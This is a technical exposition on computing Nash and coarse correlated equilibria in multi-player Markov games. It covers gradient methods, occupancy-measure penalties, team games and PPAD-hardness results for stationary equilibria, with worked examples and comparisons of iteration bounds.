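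The marginals of a joint policy are the action probabilities of each player taken separately. A joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player gains by committing to a policy of its own. A game has equilibrium collapse if the marginals of every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, and the marginals of every approximate one form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

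Zero-sum polymatrix games have this property. In such a game, each player's reward is a sum of terms that each depend on that player's action and the action of one other player, and all players' rewards add up to zero. In Kalogiannis and Panageas's Markov version, one player controls the transitions in each state, and that player can differ between states.

To prove collapse, let μ be a correlated policy and π its marginals. A deviating player's rewards depend on each opponent separately, and the transitions in each state depend on only one player. The player's best payoff is therefore the same against μ as against π, even if the opponents' actions are correlated under μ. The players' values sum to zero under both policies, so their total possible gain from deviating is also the same. Under π, no player's possible gain is negative, so if the total is at most ε, each player's gain is at most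 ε and π is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

The argument that collapse implies the relaxed requirement contains an error. Anagnostides and colleagues average the profiles in the sequence state by state and assume that the resulting correlated policy's value is the average of the profiles' values. But averaging policies doesn't average their occupancy measures, and a three-player game shows that the requirement can fail.

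At every step, player 1 chooses which of two states comes next. In each state, player 2 chooses whether player 3 pays 1 to player 1 or the other way round. Player 2 earns nothing. This is a zero-sum polymatrix game with a single controller, so it has equilibrium collapse. Now take two profiles:

- Player 1 always moves to the first state. Player 2 favours player 1 there and player 3 in the second state.
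- Player 1 always moves to the second state. Player 2 favours player 1 there and player 3 in the first state.

With an even start and γ = 0.9, player 1 earns 9 in each profile. Under any fixed policy, player 1 earns a total of zero across the two profiles, because the rewards in each state cancel. Players 2 and 3 can't change their own values. The total gain is therefore at most −18 for any π*.

Gradient steps still work in this game, because player 2's gradient is zero and player 1 faces an ordinary decision process. But the proof that the theorem covers all single-controller polymatrix games fails. The theorem does cover two-player zero-sum games and polymatrix games in which the other players interact only with the controller, such as a network defender facing several attackers who don't affect one another. In these polymatrix games, the other players' payoffs add up to minus the controller's,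 and each player's payoff depends only on that player and the controller, so together they act like a single opponent.

Both assumptions matter. Single-controller games include all one-shot games if collapse is not assumed. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar proved that finding stationary equilibria in the polymatrix class is PPAD-hard when no single player controls the transitions.

### Last-iterate convergence over a finite horizon

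The hardness result applies to stationary policies in discounted games. The same class of games becomes tractable if play ends after H stages and policies may depend on the stage. Ma (2026) proves a bound for this class in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, where "networked separable" is another name for polymatrix. Several players may influence the transitions in a state, provided that their effects are additive and each of these players is linked to every other player.

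The algorithm is an optimistic version of multiplicative updates with an entropy bonus of weight τ. In every state and stage, a player raises its old action probabilities to the power 1 − ητ, multiplies them by exp(ηQ) and normalises. It does this twice per iteration, first with the old Q-values and then with the new ones, much as in the optimistic gradient method. The Q-values move a fraction ητ of the way towards their updated targets.

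The entropy bonus gives each stage game a unique equilibrium, towards which the policies converge. It also shifts that equilibrium, which costs up to τH·ln A in the Nash gap, where A is the largest number of actions. After t iterations the gap is at most

K·(t+H+2)^{2H}·(1−ητ)^{t/2} + τH·ln A,

where K doesn't depend on t. Choosing τ in proportion to ε yields an ε-Nash equilibrium after about n²H³·ln A/ε iterations, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for the last iterate, and 1/ε replaces 1/ε².

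The proof needs a finite horizon. No stage follows the last one, so its policies converge first, and the errors at each earlier stage depend only on those at later stages. This argument has no starting point for stationary policies, because they have no last stage. Ma also assumes that all players know the rewards and transitions and see each other's policies.

For three players, five stages and two actions each, the proof's formula gives at least 2 × 10⁸ iterations at ε = 0.01, with τ ≈ 0.0014. In simulations of ten random games of this size, the gap at τ = 0.001 levelled off within 2 × 10⁷ iterations.

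### An ellipsoid method

A bound of order 1/ε² on the number of steps grows by a factor of 100 with each further decimal digit of accuracy. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose number of steps is only polynomial in log(1/ε), log L and the dimension.

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every point z* satisfying the Minty condition. At each step it checks whether the centre c approximately solves the variational inequality. If not, the Minty condition implies ⟨F(c), c − z*⟩ ≥ 0, so every z* lies in the half of the ellipsoid where ⟨F(c), c − z⟩ ≥ 0. The algorithm discards the other half and encloses the remaining one in a smaller ellipsoid.

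This basic version can fail. There may be only one point z*, and it may lie on the cutting plane itself, so the ellipsoid can keep shrinking without the centre ever becoming a good solution. The remedy is the same as in the extragradient method. The algorithm takes a trial step from c to c′ = Proj(c − ηF(c)) and cuts along F(c′) instead. The Minty condition at c′ and the geometry of projection give

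⟨F(c′), c − z*⟩ ≥ (1/η − L)·‖c − c′‖².

If c is not an ε-solution, the trial step has length at least of order ε, so every z* lies beyond the plane through c by a margin of order ε². The ellipsoid then can't shrink below a certain volume, so the algorithm must find an ε-solution before the ellipsoid gets that small.

If no z* exists, the algorithm outputs either an ε-solution or a proof that the Minty condition fails. The proof is a probability distribution over points under which the average of ⟨F(z), z − z̃⟩ is negative for every fixed z̃, which would be impossible if z* existed. Deciding whether the condition holds is coNP-complete in general, so the algorithm does not always return such a proof when the condition fails.

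Anagnostides and colleagues do not list Markov games among their applications. Over policies, the guarantee of finding an equilibrium doesn't extend to zero-sum Markov games, as the ratio game shows, or even to all single-player Markov games. It does extend to some games with common interests. The original two-state game satisfies the Minty condition with z* = (1,1), because neither player's gradient ever points away from C. But the algorithm may stop at any approximate solution, including the poor equilibrium (0,0). In the variant where G can persist after both players choose D, the condition fails because the gradients point towards different equilibria in different regions.

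Optimistic gradient methods can solve a two-player zero-sum game with a single controller if the controller uses its occupancy measure, since the operator is then monotone. However, maximising the controller's guaranteed value is already a linear programme in these variables, which standard methods solve in polynomial time.

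## Two-player zero-sum games and team games with one adversary

When both players of a zero-sum game influence the transitions, each player's set of possible occupancy measures depends on the other's policy, so the linear programme for single-controller games does not apply. Policy gradients can still find an equilibrium if one player learns much faster than the other, or if a penalty makes one player's best response unique. The bounds are polynomial, but their exponents are far too large to predict running times.

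### Descending the best-response value

Let V(π₁,π₂) be player 2's normalised value. Player 2 maximises it and player 1 minimises it. Shapley's theorem gives the game a value v*, which each player can guarantee whatever the other does. The best-response value

V⁺(π₁) = max_{π₂} V(π₁,π₂)

is what player 1 concedes to an opponent who responds optimally. Its minimum is v*.

V⁺ need not be convex, but gradient domination still limits how far a stationary point can be from the minimum. Let π₂ be a best response to π₁. No policy guarantees player 2 more than v*, so player 1 has some reply to π₂ that concedes at most v*. Hence

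V⁺(π₁) − v* ≤ V(π₁,π₂) − min_{π₁′} V(π₁′,π₂),

and the right-hand side is at most C times the reduction that player 1's gradient predicts, where C is the mismatch coefficient. If π₂ is the only best response, this gradient is also the gradient of V⁺, by Danskin's theorem. Player 1 could then minimise V⁺ by ordinary gradient descent.

The difficulty is that best responses are often not unique. Consider a zero-sum variant of the two-state game in which player 1 pays player 2 one unit per step in G. From G, play stays in G if the two actions match and moves to B otherwise. From B it returns with probability 1/2, and as before γ = 0.9 and the start is even. If the players choose C in G with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, the actions match with probability ½ + 2xy, and the flow constraint gives

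V = 0.5 / (1 − 1.8xy).

The equilibrium is x = y = 0, with value 0.5. The best-response value is V⁺ = 0.5/(1 − 0.9|x|), which has a kink at the equilibrium. When x changes sign, player 2's best response switches from one deterministic action in G to the other.

### Two learning rates

A player that doesn't know the game can't compute a best response, but it can approximate one by learning much faster than its opponent. Daskalakis and colleagues analyse this two-timescale method. Both players follow projected policy gradients estimated from their own trajectories, and player 1's step size η₁ is much smaller than player 2's η₂. They compare the method with Condon's older result that, in a simpler class of games, play converges if one player improves its policy gradually while the other best-responds in every round.

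The guarantee concerns only the slow player. After N episodes, the policies π₁ᵗ that player 1 has used satisfy

E[ (1/N) Σₜ V⁺(π₁ᵗ) ] − v* ≤ ε.

A policy drawn at random from player 1's run is therefore nearly optimal on average. The theorem doesn't cover player 1's last policy or any policy of player 2.

The two-state variant shows why player 2 has to be left out. With small steps and exact gradients, x changes at a rate proportional to −η₁y and y at a rate proportional to η₂x, with the same factor in both. The players move along ellipses on which x²/η₁ + y²/η₂ is constant. Finite steps slowly push them outwards until player 2 reaches the boundary, y = ±½, after which x stays within about ½√(η₁/η₂) of zero. If player 2's steps are 10,000 times as long as player 1's, player 1 is never more than 0.005 from its equilibrium probability, and V⁺ is at most 0.0023 above the value of the game. Player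 2 keeps swinging between always and never playing C. At either extreme, a best-responding opponent would hold it to 0.345 instead of 0.5.

To obtain policies for both players, we can run the method twice, exchanging the roles, and keep the slow player's policy from each run. If each policy is within ε of the best value its player can guarantee, the two form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, because their value against each other is within ε of v* and a best response can move it at most ε past v*. The players must agree in advance who learns slowly, so the method isn't fully independent.

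V⁺ is not differentiable everywhere, so the proof replaces it with its Moreau envelope, a smoothed version that minimizes V⁺ plus a quadratic penalty for distance, and shows that the envelope's gradient becomes small on average. This works because player 1 changes its policy so slowly that player 2's policy achieves nearly the value of a best response, though the policy itself may not be close to one.

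The price is a very large bound. For unnormalised values, rewards between −1 and 1 and smallest stopping probability ζ, the number of episodes is of order

A_max^{10.75} S^{1.25} C_μ^{17.5} / (ζ^{48.5} ε^{12.5}),

where C_μ measures the visits under best responses relative to the initial distribution. With gradient noise of fixed variance, the general argument needs step sizes of order ε⁸ and ε⁴ and about ε⁻¹⁰ episodes. Exploration accounts for the remaining ε^(−2.5), because the floor under the action probabilities must shrink with ε.

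In the two-state variant, C_μ is 1.82. For a normalised accuracy of 0.01, which is 0.1 on the unnormalised scale, the formula gives about 10⁶⁹ episodes before multiplying by its unspecified constant. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents. In the small-step analysis of the example, a ratio η₁/η₂ of order ε² is enough, while the theorem uses ε^(4.5).

### A penalty on the occupancy measure

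Convergence for both players requires a way to stop player 2's best response from jumping. Kalogiannis and colleagues, in their 2025 work on convex Markov games, subtract a quadratic penalty from player 2's objective:

V_reg(π₁,π₂) = V(π₁,π₂) − (μ_reg/2)‖λ₂‖².

Here λ₂ is player 2's occupancy measure and μ_reg > 0 is a small coefficient, unrelated to the initial distribution μ. The penalty lowers the pseudo-reward of each state-action pair by μ_reg λ₂(s,a₂), which is larger for pairs that player 2 visits more often. Player 2 can estimate the penalty from its own experience.

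For fixed π₁, the value V is concave in λ₂, and the penalty makes the objective strongly concave. It therefore has one maximiser, and if every state has positive initial probability, this measure comes from only one policy. In the two-state variant near x = 0, player 2's best response becomes

y ≈ 1.8x/μ_reg,

until it reaches ±½ at |x| ≈ 0.28μ_reg. The jump has become a steep but continuous slope.

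The penalty also makes gradient ascent converge geometrically for player 2. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the map from λ₂ back to the policy, let gap₂ be player 2's possible gain in V_reg, and let r be the distance from λ₂ to the optimal measure. Moving λ₂ in a straight line towards the optimum raises the objective at an initial rate of at least gap₂ + (μ_reg/2)r², by strong concavity. The policy moves at a speed of at most Kr. If g is the largest gain per unit of policy change that the gradient predicts, then gKr ≥ gap₂ + (μ_reg/2)r². Dividing by r and minimising the right-hand side over r gives

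g² ≥ (2μ_reg/K²) · gap₂.

This inequality bounds the gap by a multiple of g², which near the optimum is much smaller than the multiple of g given by ordinary gradient domination.

Kalogiannis and colleagues use a closely related inequality, the proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which is designed for projected steps. Let ℓ be the smoothness constant of V_reg. The condition requires a constant μ_PL > 0 with

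max_z [ ⟨∇₂V_reg, z − π₂⟩ − (ℓ/2)‖z − π₂‖² ] ≥ (μ_PL/ℓ) · gap₂,

where z ranges over player 2's policies. The left-hand side is the rise in value that smoothness guarantees for a projected step of size 1/ℓ. Each such step therefore closes at least a fraction μ_PL/ℓ of the remaining gap.

### A best response that changes gradually

Kalogiannis and colleagues also prove that player 2's best response is a Lipschitz function of π₁. A shorter argument gives a better constant. Strong concavity in λ₂ implies quadratic growth: a policy at distance δ from the best response loses at least (m/2)δ², where m = μ_reg/K². Let π₂ and π₂′ be the best responses to π₁ and π₁′. Each is worse than the other against the opponent for which the other is optimal, so adding the two losses gives

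m‖π₂ − π₂′‖² ≤ [V_reg(π₁,π₂) − V_reg(π₁,π₂′)] − [V_reg(π₁′,π₂) − V_reg(π₁′,π₂′)].

By smoothness, the right-hand side is at most ℓ‖π₁ − π₁′‖·‖π₂ − π₂′‖. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ℓ/m, which grows as 1/μ_reg. This is the right order, since the slope in the two-state variant is 1.8/μ_reg. The published constant, ℓ/√(m·μ_PL), grows as μ_reg^(−3/2) because the published μ_PL is proportional to μ_reg².

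If player 2's best response is Lipschitz continuous with constant L*, then the gradient of the regularised best-response value, max_{π₂} V_reg, is Lipschitz continuous with constant at most ℓ(1 + L*). Player 1 can therefore use a step size of order 1/(ℓ(1 + L*)).

The penalty belongs only in player 2's objective. The summary of the alternating algorithm puts it in player 1's gradient, but the appendix's analysis and the summary of the nested algorithm put it in player 2's. Player 1 follows the gradient of the original V because it can't observe how its policy affects λ₂. The proof treats the omitted penalty as a gradient error proportional to μ_reg.

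The regularisation biases the equilibrium only slightly. If both players' updates leave their policies unchanged, player 1 plays a best response in the original game. Player 2 maximises V_reg and, since ‖λ₂‖² is at most 1, loses at most μ_reg/2 in V. The pair is therefore a μ_reg/2-Nash equilibrium, so choosing μ_reg proportional to ε is enough for an ε-Nash equilibrium.

### Nested and alternating updates

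In the nested method, player 2 takes many gradient steps on V_reg before each step by player 1. In the two-state variant with μ_reg = 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, suppose player 1 starts at x = 0.4 and player 2 finds its exact best response each time. Then x takes about 120 steps to get close to zero. After that, every step multiplies x by about 0.19, and y shrinks with it, so both players converge.

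The general bound is of order ε^(−11/2), up to a logarithmic factor. The number of outer steps needed to reach a point with predicted gain ε is of order 1/ε² times the smoothness constant, which grows as ε^(−3/2), giving order ε^(−7/2) outer steps. Each outer step needs order ε^(−2) inner steps, because each inner step closes only a fraction μ_PL/ℓ of player 2's gap.

The alternating method drops the inner loop. In each iteration, player 1 takes one step, then player 2 takes one longer step using player 1's new policy. The proof combines player 1's best-response value and player 2's distance from it into one function that decreases at every iteration, apart from gradient errors. The stated bound is ε⁻⁶, but the same argument gives ε⁻⁵ with the theorem's step size, which is of order ε³.

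The published proof derives the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition through an intermediate bound on the distance to the optimum, which makes μ_PL proportional to μ_reg². A direct comparison avoids this loss. A projected step of length δ raises V_reg by at least (ℓ/2)δ², and afterwards g is at most 2ℓδ, as in the proof for potential games. The inequality for g² then gives

remaining gap ≤ (K²/(2μ_reg)) · 4ℓ²δ² ≤ (4K²ℓ/μ_reg) · rise.

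So each step closes a fraction of the gap proportional to μ_reg rather than μ_reg². The same comparison gives a μ_PL proportional to μ_reg. The table shows how this changes the bounds for exact gradients, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Quantity | Published order | With the direct arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the best response | ε^(−3/2) | ε⁻¹ |
| Outer steps, nested method | ε^(−7/2) | ε⁻³ |
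| Inner steps per outer step | ε⁻² | ε⁻¹ |
| All steps, nested method | ε^(−11/2) | ε⁻⁴ |
| All steps, alternating method | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻⁴ |

The other factors in the bound matter even more. For the alternating method, they include (A₁+A₂)¹⁹, S⁶, the 49th power of the horizon and the 11th power of 1/minₛ μ(s). With two states, two actions each, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 10⁷⁷ iterations if we set the utility's constants to 1. These powers arise because the proof repeatedly multiplies the constants of the occupancy map and its inverse.

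Each iteration also uses many trajectories when the players estimate their gradients. For the alternating method, the general theorem requires batches of order ε⁻⁷ for player 2, although the version for Markov games gives ε⁻⁵. With batches of order ε⁻⁷ and ε⁻⁶ iterations, the total is of order ε⁻¹³, which is close to the two-timescale method's ε^(−12.5), but it covers both players.

If both players' utilities are already strongly concave in their own occupancy measures, the penalty is unnecessary. Both methods then need only on the order of log(1/ε) outer or alternating steps. For the alternating method, the guarantee holds for the last iterate in expectation. Ordinary rewards never satisfy this assumption because they make the utility linear. Even when it holds, the number of trajectories remains polynomial in 1/ε because the batches must still grow.

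### Speed and bias in repeated rock-paper-scissors

Kalogiannis and colleagues test both methods on repeated rock-paper-scissors with an added dummy action that is worse than the other three. The state is the previous pair of actions, so there are 16 states. In equilibrium, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability and never use the dummy action. They run each setting 100 times from random policies, with a step size of 0.1 for both players. The nested method uses 10 or 100 inner steps.

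Exploitability, the amount that best responses can gain, falls in all three settings but levels off at a small positive value. Kalogiannis and colleagues attribute this remaining error to the penalty. A larger coefficient speeds up convergence but increases the remaining error. More inner steps make the decline steadier.

The speed comes from the penalty, as one-shot matching pennies illustrates. Without the penalty, alternating steps neither approach the equilibrium nor spiral away from it. With it, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about √(1 − ημ_reg), apart from oscillations. At η = μ_reg = 0.1, reducing the distance tenfold takes about 460 rounds, and halving μ_reg doubles this number.

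The bias depends on the equilibrium. Suppose player 2 wins 2 if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise. In the unregularised equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/3. The penalty shifts player 1's probability to 1/3 − μ_reg/9 and leaves player 2's unchanged, so player 2 could gain μ_reg/9 by deviating.

Rock-paper-scissors is a favourable test by comparison, because the penalty pushes the policies towards even mixing and the equilibrium already mixes evenly over the three useful actions. In a one-shot version where the dummy action always loses c, the penalty doesn't move the equilibrium unless μ_reg exceeds 3c. The experiment also uses the same step size for both players, although the theorem for alternating updates requires a much smaller one for player 1. It therefore supports using the penalty but doesn't test whether the step sizes need to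 differ.

### A team against one adversary

The same approach works when a team of players with a common interest replaces player 1. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides et al., 2022) considers n team members who share one reward and an adversary who gains what the team loses. The members choose their actions independently. The game is a two-player zero-sum game if the team has one member, and a common-reward game if the adversary's actions have no effect. The results also hold if the members' rewards differ but have a potential function for every fixed policy of the adversary.

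In each round of the IPGmax algorithm, every team member takes one projected gradient step, and the adversary then switches to a best response. The team's policies approach a near-stationary point of the best-response value V⁺. Unlike in the two-player game, this point can be far from the minimum. For example, if the adversary's actions have no effect, the team may stop at the poor equilibrium (0,0) of the original two-state game.

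The adversary's final best response usually doesn't form a Nash equilibrium with the team's policies. In the matching variant above, if player 1 has reached x = 0, every policy of player 2 is a best response. A standard solver may return "always C", against which player 1 would switch to D. The algorithm must find a best response that also gives the team no incentive to deviate.

A linear programme finds one. Fix the team's policies at an exact stationary point of V⁺, and let V*(s) be the adversary's best unnormalised value from state s. If the initial distribution covers every state, all best responses have these same values. The derivative of V with respect to member k's probability of action aₖ in state s is then

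Σ_b λ(s,b) · E[ r + γV*(s′) | s, aₖ, b ],

where λ is the adversary's occupancy measure, r is its reward, and the expectation averages over the teammates' actions and the next state. This is linear in λ. So are the flow constraints, the requirement that the adversary use only optimal actions, and the requirement that no member have a first-order gain.

The programme has a solution because, at a stationary point on a kink, some weighted average of the gradients at different best responses leaves no permitted direction of improvement. Averaging the corresponding occupancy measures gives a single policy with this average gradient. Gradient domination, applied to each team member separately, then implies that no member can gain by deviating, so the solution and the team's policies form a Nash equilibrium. In the matching variant, the programme returns y = 0.

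Kalogiannis and colleagues derive their linear programme differently. They write the team's problem as a nonlinear programme with non-convex constraints, show that its optima have Lagrange multipliers, and relate these multipliers to the adversary's state visits. They then relax the constraints to extend the result to the near-stationary points that gradient steps reach.

As in potential games, the bound for the gradient steps depends on the sum of the players' action counts, including the adversary's. The size of the linear programme above also doesn't grow with the product of these counts, because the programme has one inequality for each state and each team member's action. Ten members with two actions each give 20 inequalities per state. Calculating the expectations exactly can still require summing over joint actions if the rewards are stored as an unstructured table.

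A penalty on the adversary's occupancy measure makes the adversary's best response unique, which removes the need for the linear programme. Once the team reaches a near-stationary point, its policies and the adversary's current best response form an approximate equilibrium. Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas used this penalty for team games in 2024. In a later paper, Kalogiannis and colleagues report that the 2024 work proved only a weaker form of continuity for the best response, because it compared occupancy measures whose feasible sets change with the team's policies. Comparing policies avoids this problem. The later paper's general theorems for nested and alternating steps assume only smoothness on the minimising side, so they also apply to a team.

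### Updating values state by state

If the rewards and transitions are known and the payoffs are ordinary discounted rewards, Shapley's method is far faster because each round multiplies the error in the values by at most γ. If the values are within δ of the truth, the resulting policies lose at most 2γδ/(1−γ). With rewards in [0,1] and γ = 0.9, 72 rounds are enough for an unnormalised loss of 0.1, or 0.01 on the normalised scale. In a two-state game, this requires solving 144 matrix games.

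Several learning methods combine this idea with gradient steps. Wei and colleagues (2021) keep an estimate of each state's payoff table, let the players take optimistic gradient steps in that table, and update the values more slowly than the policies. Cen and colleagues (2022) use multiplicative updates with an entropy bonus, similar to Ma's finite-horizon method described earlier. Within each state, the players face a slowly changing zero-sum matrix game, whose operator is monotone. The updates omit the state-visit factor, as natural gradients do. Both methods have last-iterate guarantees.

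Daskalakis and colleagues discuss a result of Lee and colleagues in which optimistic gradient methods converge geometrically in finite-horizon games with known transitions. The rate depends on a constant that can be arbitrarily small even in matrix games of fixed size, so the game's size alone does not bound the number of steps.

Players can also learn from experience. Nash V-learning, by Bai and colleagues, has near-optimal sample complexity with no mismatch coefficient, but its policies depend on the history of play, not only on the current state. Cai and colleagues (2023) prove convergence in infinite-horizon games when players observe only the rewards they receive.

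All these methods use the Bellman equation to summarise the future by one number per state, which is not possible for general utilities. There may be no stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, as in the earlier example of a player who wants to spend half its time in one state. A method that finds the best action separately in each state can therefore have nothing to converge to.

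Including the occupancy penalty ‖λ₂‖² in player 2's objective also means that even a game with ordinary rewards no longer has a Bellman equation. An entropy bonus on the action probabilities in each state preserves the equation because it acts as an extra reward at every step. This makes the entropy bonus the more convenient regulariser for ordinary rewards. For general utilities, policy gradients can still be computed using pseudo-rewards.

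## General games: hardness results and weaker guarantees

The iteration bounds so far rely on special structure, such as a potential or opposed interests. For general Markov games, a bound polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε would imply efficient algorithms for a large class of problems for which none have been found in decades. The difficulty remains even when players take turns or one player controls the transitions. Gradient methods still have local guarantees near some equilibria, and players can use them to search for an equilibrium and then check the quality of the result.

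### The class PPAD

NP-hardness doesn't suit equilibrium problems well, because an equilibrium always exists and the task is only to find it. The usual benchmark is a problem called End-of-the-Line, which concerns a directed graph with 2ᴺ nodes, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing edge. Two small circuits compute any node's predecessor and successor. Node 0 has a successor but no predecessor, so a path starts there, and it must end somewhere because the graph is finite. The task is to find any node other than node 0 where a path starts or ends. Following the path from node 0 always works, but at N = 100 it can take about 10³⁰ steps.

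PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete. One-shot games are a special case of Markov games, so finding a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game is PPAD-hard. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game.

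These results limit gradient methods because each step takes little computation. With two players, computing the exact gradients only requires solving linear equations. If the number of steps were polynomial in S, A₁, A₂, 1/(1−γ) and 1/ε, the method would run in polynomial time, and every problem in PPAD could then be solved in polynomial time. The same would follow if the number of steps were also polynomial in the mismatch coefficient C, since C is at most S/(1−γ) under a uniform initial distribution. However, PPAD-hardness concerns the worst case, and typical games may be much easier.

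### Accuracy and queries

Hardness results also differ in the accuracy they cover. If a problem is hard at ε = 1/S, no method can have a bound polynomial in S and 1/ε unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. A bound such as S^(1/ε) would still be possible, because it is exponential at that accuracy. Hardness at a constant ε rules out this bound too. Hardness at exponentially small ε rules out only bounds polynomial in log(1/ε), like that of the ellipsoid method.

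Query lower bounds count how many times an algorithm must evaluate a function or its gradient, however much it computes in between, and they don't depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. But a two-player Markov game has only 2S·A₁A₂ rewards and S²·A₁A₂ transition probabilities, so an algorithm that can look them up can read them all. If solving such a game takes exponential time, that time must therefore go to computation rather than queries.

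### Turn-based games

In a turn-based game, also called a perfect-information game, only one player has a choice in each state. A one-shot game of this kind is trivial, so any hardness must come from the transitions. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford proved PPAD-hardness for games with many players, and Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved it for two-player games. Both results hold at γ = 1/2 and some unspecified constant ε.

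*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) gives a simpler proof with an explicit constant. The problem is PPAD-hard for every normalised ε below (3−2√2)/288, about 0.0006, even if the two players strictly alternate and have at most two actions per state. Here an ε-equilibrium means that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, from any starting state.

The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem. Each node of a circuit takes the value 0, 1 or ⊥ ("unclear"). NOT and OR gates must give the usual outputs when their inputs determine them. A PURIFY gate copies a clear input to two outputs, and at least one output must be clear even if the input isn't. The circuit can contain loops, and the task is to find node values that satisfy every gate.

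In the game, each node u becomes a state in which one player chooses 0 or 1, with probability p_u of choosing 1. The node has the value 0 if p_u is at most 0.049, 1 if it is at least 0.931, and ⊥ otherwise. Choosing 1 gives the other player a reward of 1. The player who chooses receives no reward at that step, so its choice affects its own return only through the states that follow.

In an example NOT gate with input u and output v, player 1 controls v and player 2 controls u. At v, action 0 leads to u, where player 1 earns p_u on average. Action 1 leads to a state that gives player 1 a fixed reward, say 0.65, after which no player earns anything. On the normalised scale, action 1 is worth 0.65/4 = 0.1625. Action 0 is worth between p_u/4 and p_u/4 + 1/12, because the rewards after u can add at most 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/12.

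- If u has the value 0, action 0 is worth at most 0.096. Player 1 loses at least 0.0046 if p_v is below 0.931.
- If u has the value 1, action 0 is worth at least 0.232. Player 1 loses at least 0.0034 if p_v is above 0.049.

Both losses exceed 0.0006, so v has the correct value in an ε-equilibrium. For an OR gate, one action leads to a randomly chosen input. For a PURIFY gate, the two output states offer different fixed rewards, so they switch from 0 to 1 at different values of p_u, and at least one of them has a clear value of 0 or 1. Pure-Circuit remains PPAD-complete when the nodes split into two groups, with each gate's inputs in one group and its outputs in the other, so two players are enough for the hardness result.

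Loops force the players to randomise. If a PURIFY gate copies the output of a NOT gate back to the NOT gate's input, neither node can be 0 or 1, because player 1 wants its action to differ from player 2's and player 2 wants the actions to match, as in matching pennies.

These games have small smoothness constants. With two actions per player and γ = 1/2, the general bound on the pseudo-gradient's Lipschitz constant is 32 for unnormalised values, for any number of states. Under a uniform initial distribution, C is at most 2S. Short horizons and moderate constants are therefore not enough for a polynomial bound. It also requires a condition that keeps the steps from cycling, such as a potential or the Minty condition.

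The difficulty also depends on the policies being stationary. If policies can depend on the time step, backward induction solves turn-based games easily. The player who moves last picks its best action, then the player before it does the same, and so on. At γ = 1/2, all rewards after the first 11 steps add up to less than 0.0005, so backward induction over 11 steps gives an ε-equilibrium at an accuracy for which stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to find.

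Hansen and Nie prove that two-player turn-based games with rational data always have a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities, and that finding one is PPAD-complete. They also construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium has irrational probabilities. With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

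### Correlated play and single-controller games

In a one-shot game, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium because a linear programme can compute it. In a turn-based game, only one player chooses an action in each state, so there are no actions to correlate within a state, and every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is already a Nash equilibrium. Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore no easier than finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in these games.

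Single-controller games allow more correlation. Their Nash equilibria are hard to find because the class includes all one-shot games, but the complexity of their coarse correlated equilibria was open until July 2026, when Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that finding a stationary one is PPAD-complete, even with two players and two actions each. At γ = 1/16, finding an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, from any starting state, is hard for every normalised ε below 1/65,536.

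A longer horizon doesn't make the problem easier. Suppose the game stays in its current state with a fixed probability at every step, whatever the players do. This slows movement between states, so the modified game with a large γ has the same values as the original game with a smaller γ. Farina and colleagues use this to extend the hardness result to every fixed γ from 1/16 up to 1.

Their construction also encodes a Pure-Circuit instance. The controller's action determines the next state, the other player earns 1 for matching the controller, and the controller earns 1 when the other player chooses 1. The players' actions can be correlated in equilibrium. In one example, in a certain state, both players choose 0 with probability 4/5 and both choose 1 otherwise, so they always match. If they randomised independently with the same probabilities, they would match with probability only 17/25,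 and the player who wants to match would do better by always choosing 0, which matches with probability 4/5. This game therefore lacks equilibrium collapse.

Farina and colleagues argue that single-controller games with equilibrium collapse cannot be hard, because the optimistic method of Anagnostides and colleagues would solve them. But that method's convergence proof covers only some games with equilibrium collapse.

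An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute if the players share a random draw only once, at the start, to select a stationary policy profile for the whole game. If the controller learns over occupancy measures and the other player over policies, each player's payoff is linear in its own variable. Standard learning algorithms then ensure that neither player could have done much better with one fixed policy, so a random draw from the profiles they used is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Averaging these profiles state by state into one stationary joint policy would generally change the players' payoffs.

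The hardness result is weaker if the players' gains from deviating are measured only under one initial distribution, because the average gain can be small even if a few states violate their gates badly. In this case, Farina and colleagues prove hardness for ε below κ/S², where S is the number of states and κ is about 10⁻⁷ at γ = 1/16. With 100 states, ε must be below about 10⁻¹¹. Hardness at constant accuracy would follow from an unproved conjecture that it is PPAD-hard to satisfy even a large fraction of a circuit's gates.

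The table lists the results for stationary equilibria of two-player games, with ε on the normalised scale.

| Game | Equilibrium | Gains limited | Hard for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based, γ = 1/2 | Nash or coarse correlated | From every state | Some constant ε | Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang |
| Turn-based, γ = 1/2 | Nash or coarse correlated | From every state | ε < 0.00059 | Hansen and Nie |
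| Single controller, γ = 1/16 | Coarse correlated | From every state | ε < 1/65,536 | Farina and colleagues |
| Single controller, γ = 1/16 | Coarse correlated | Under one initial distribution | ε < κ/S² | Farina and colleagues |
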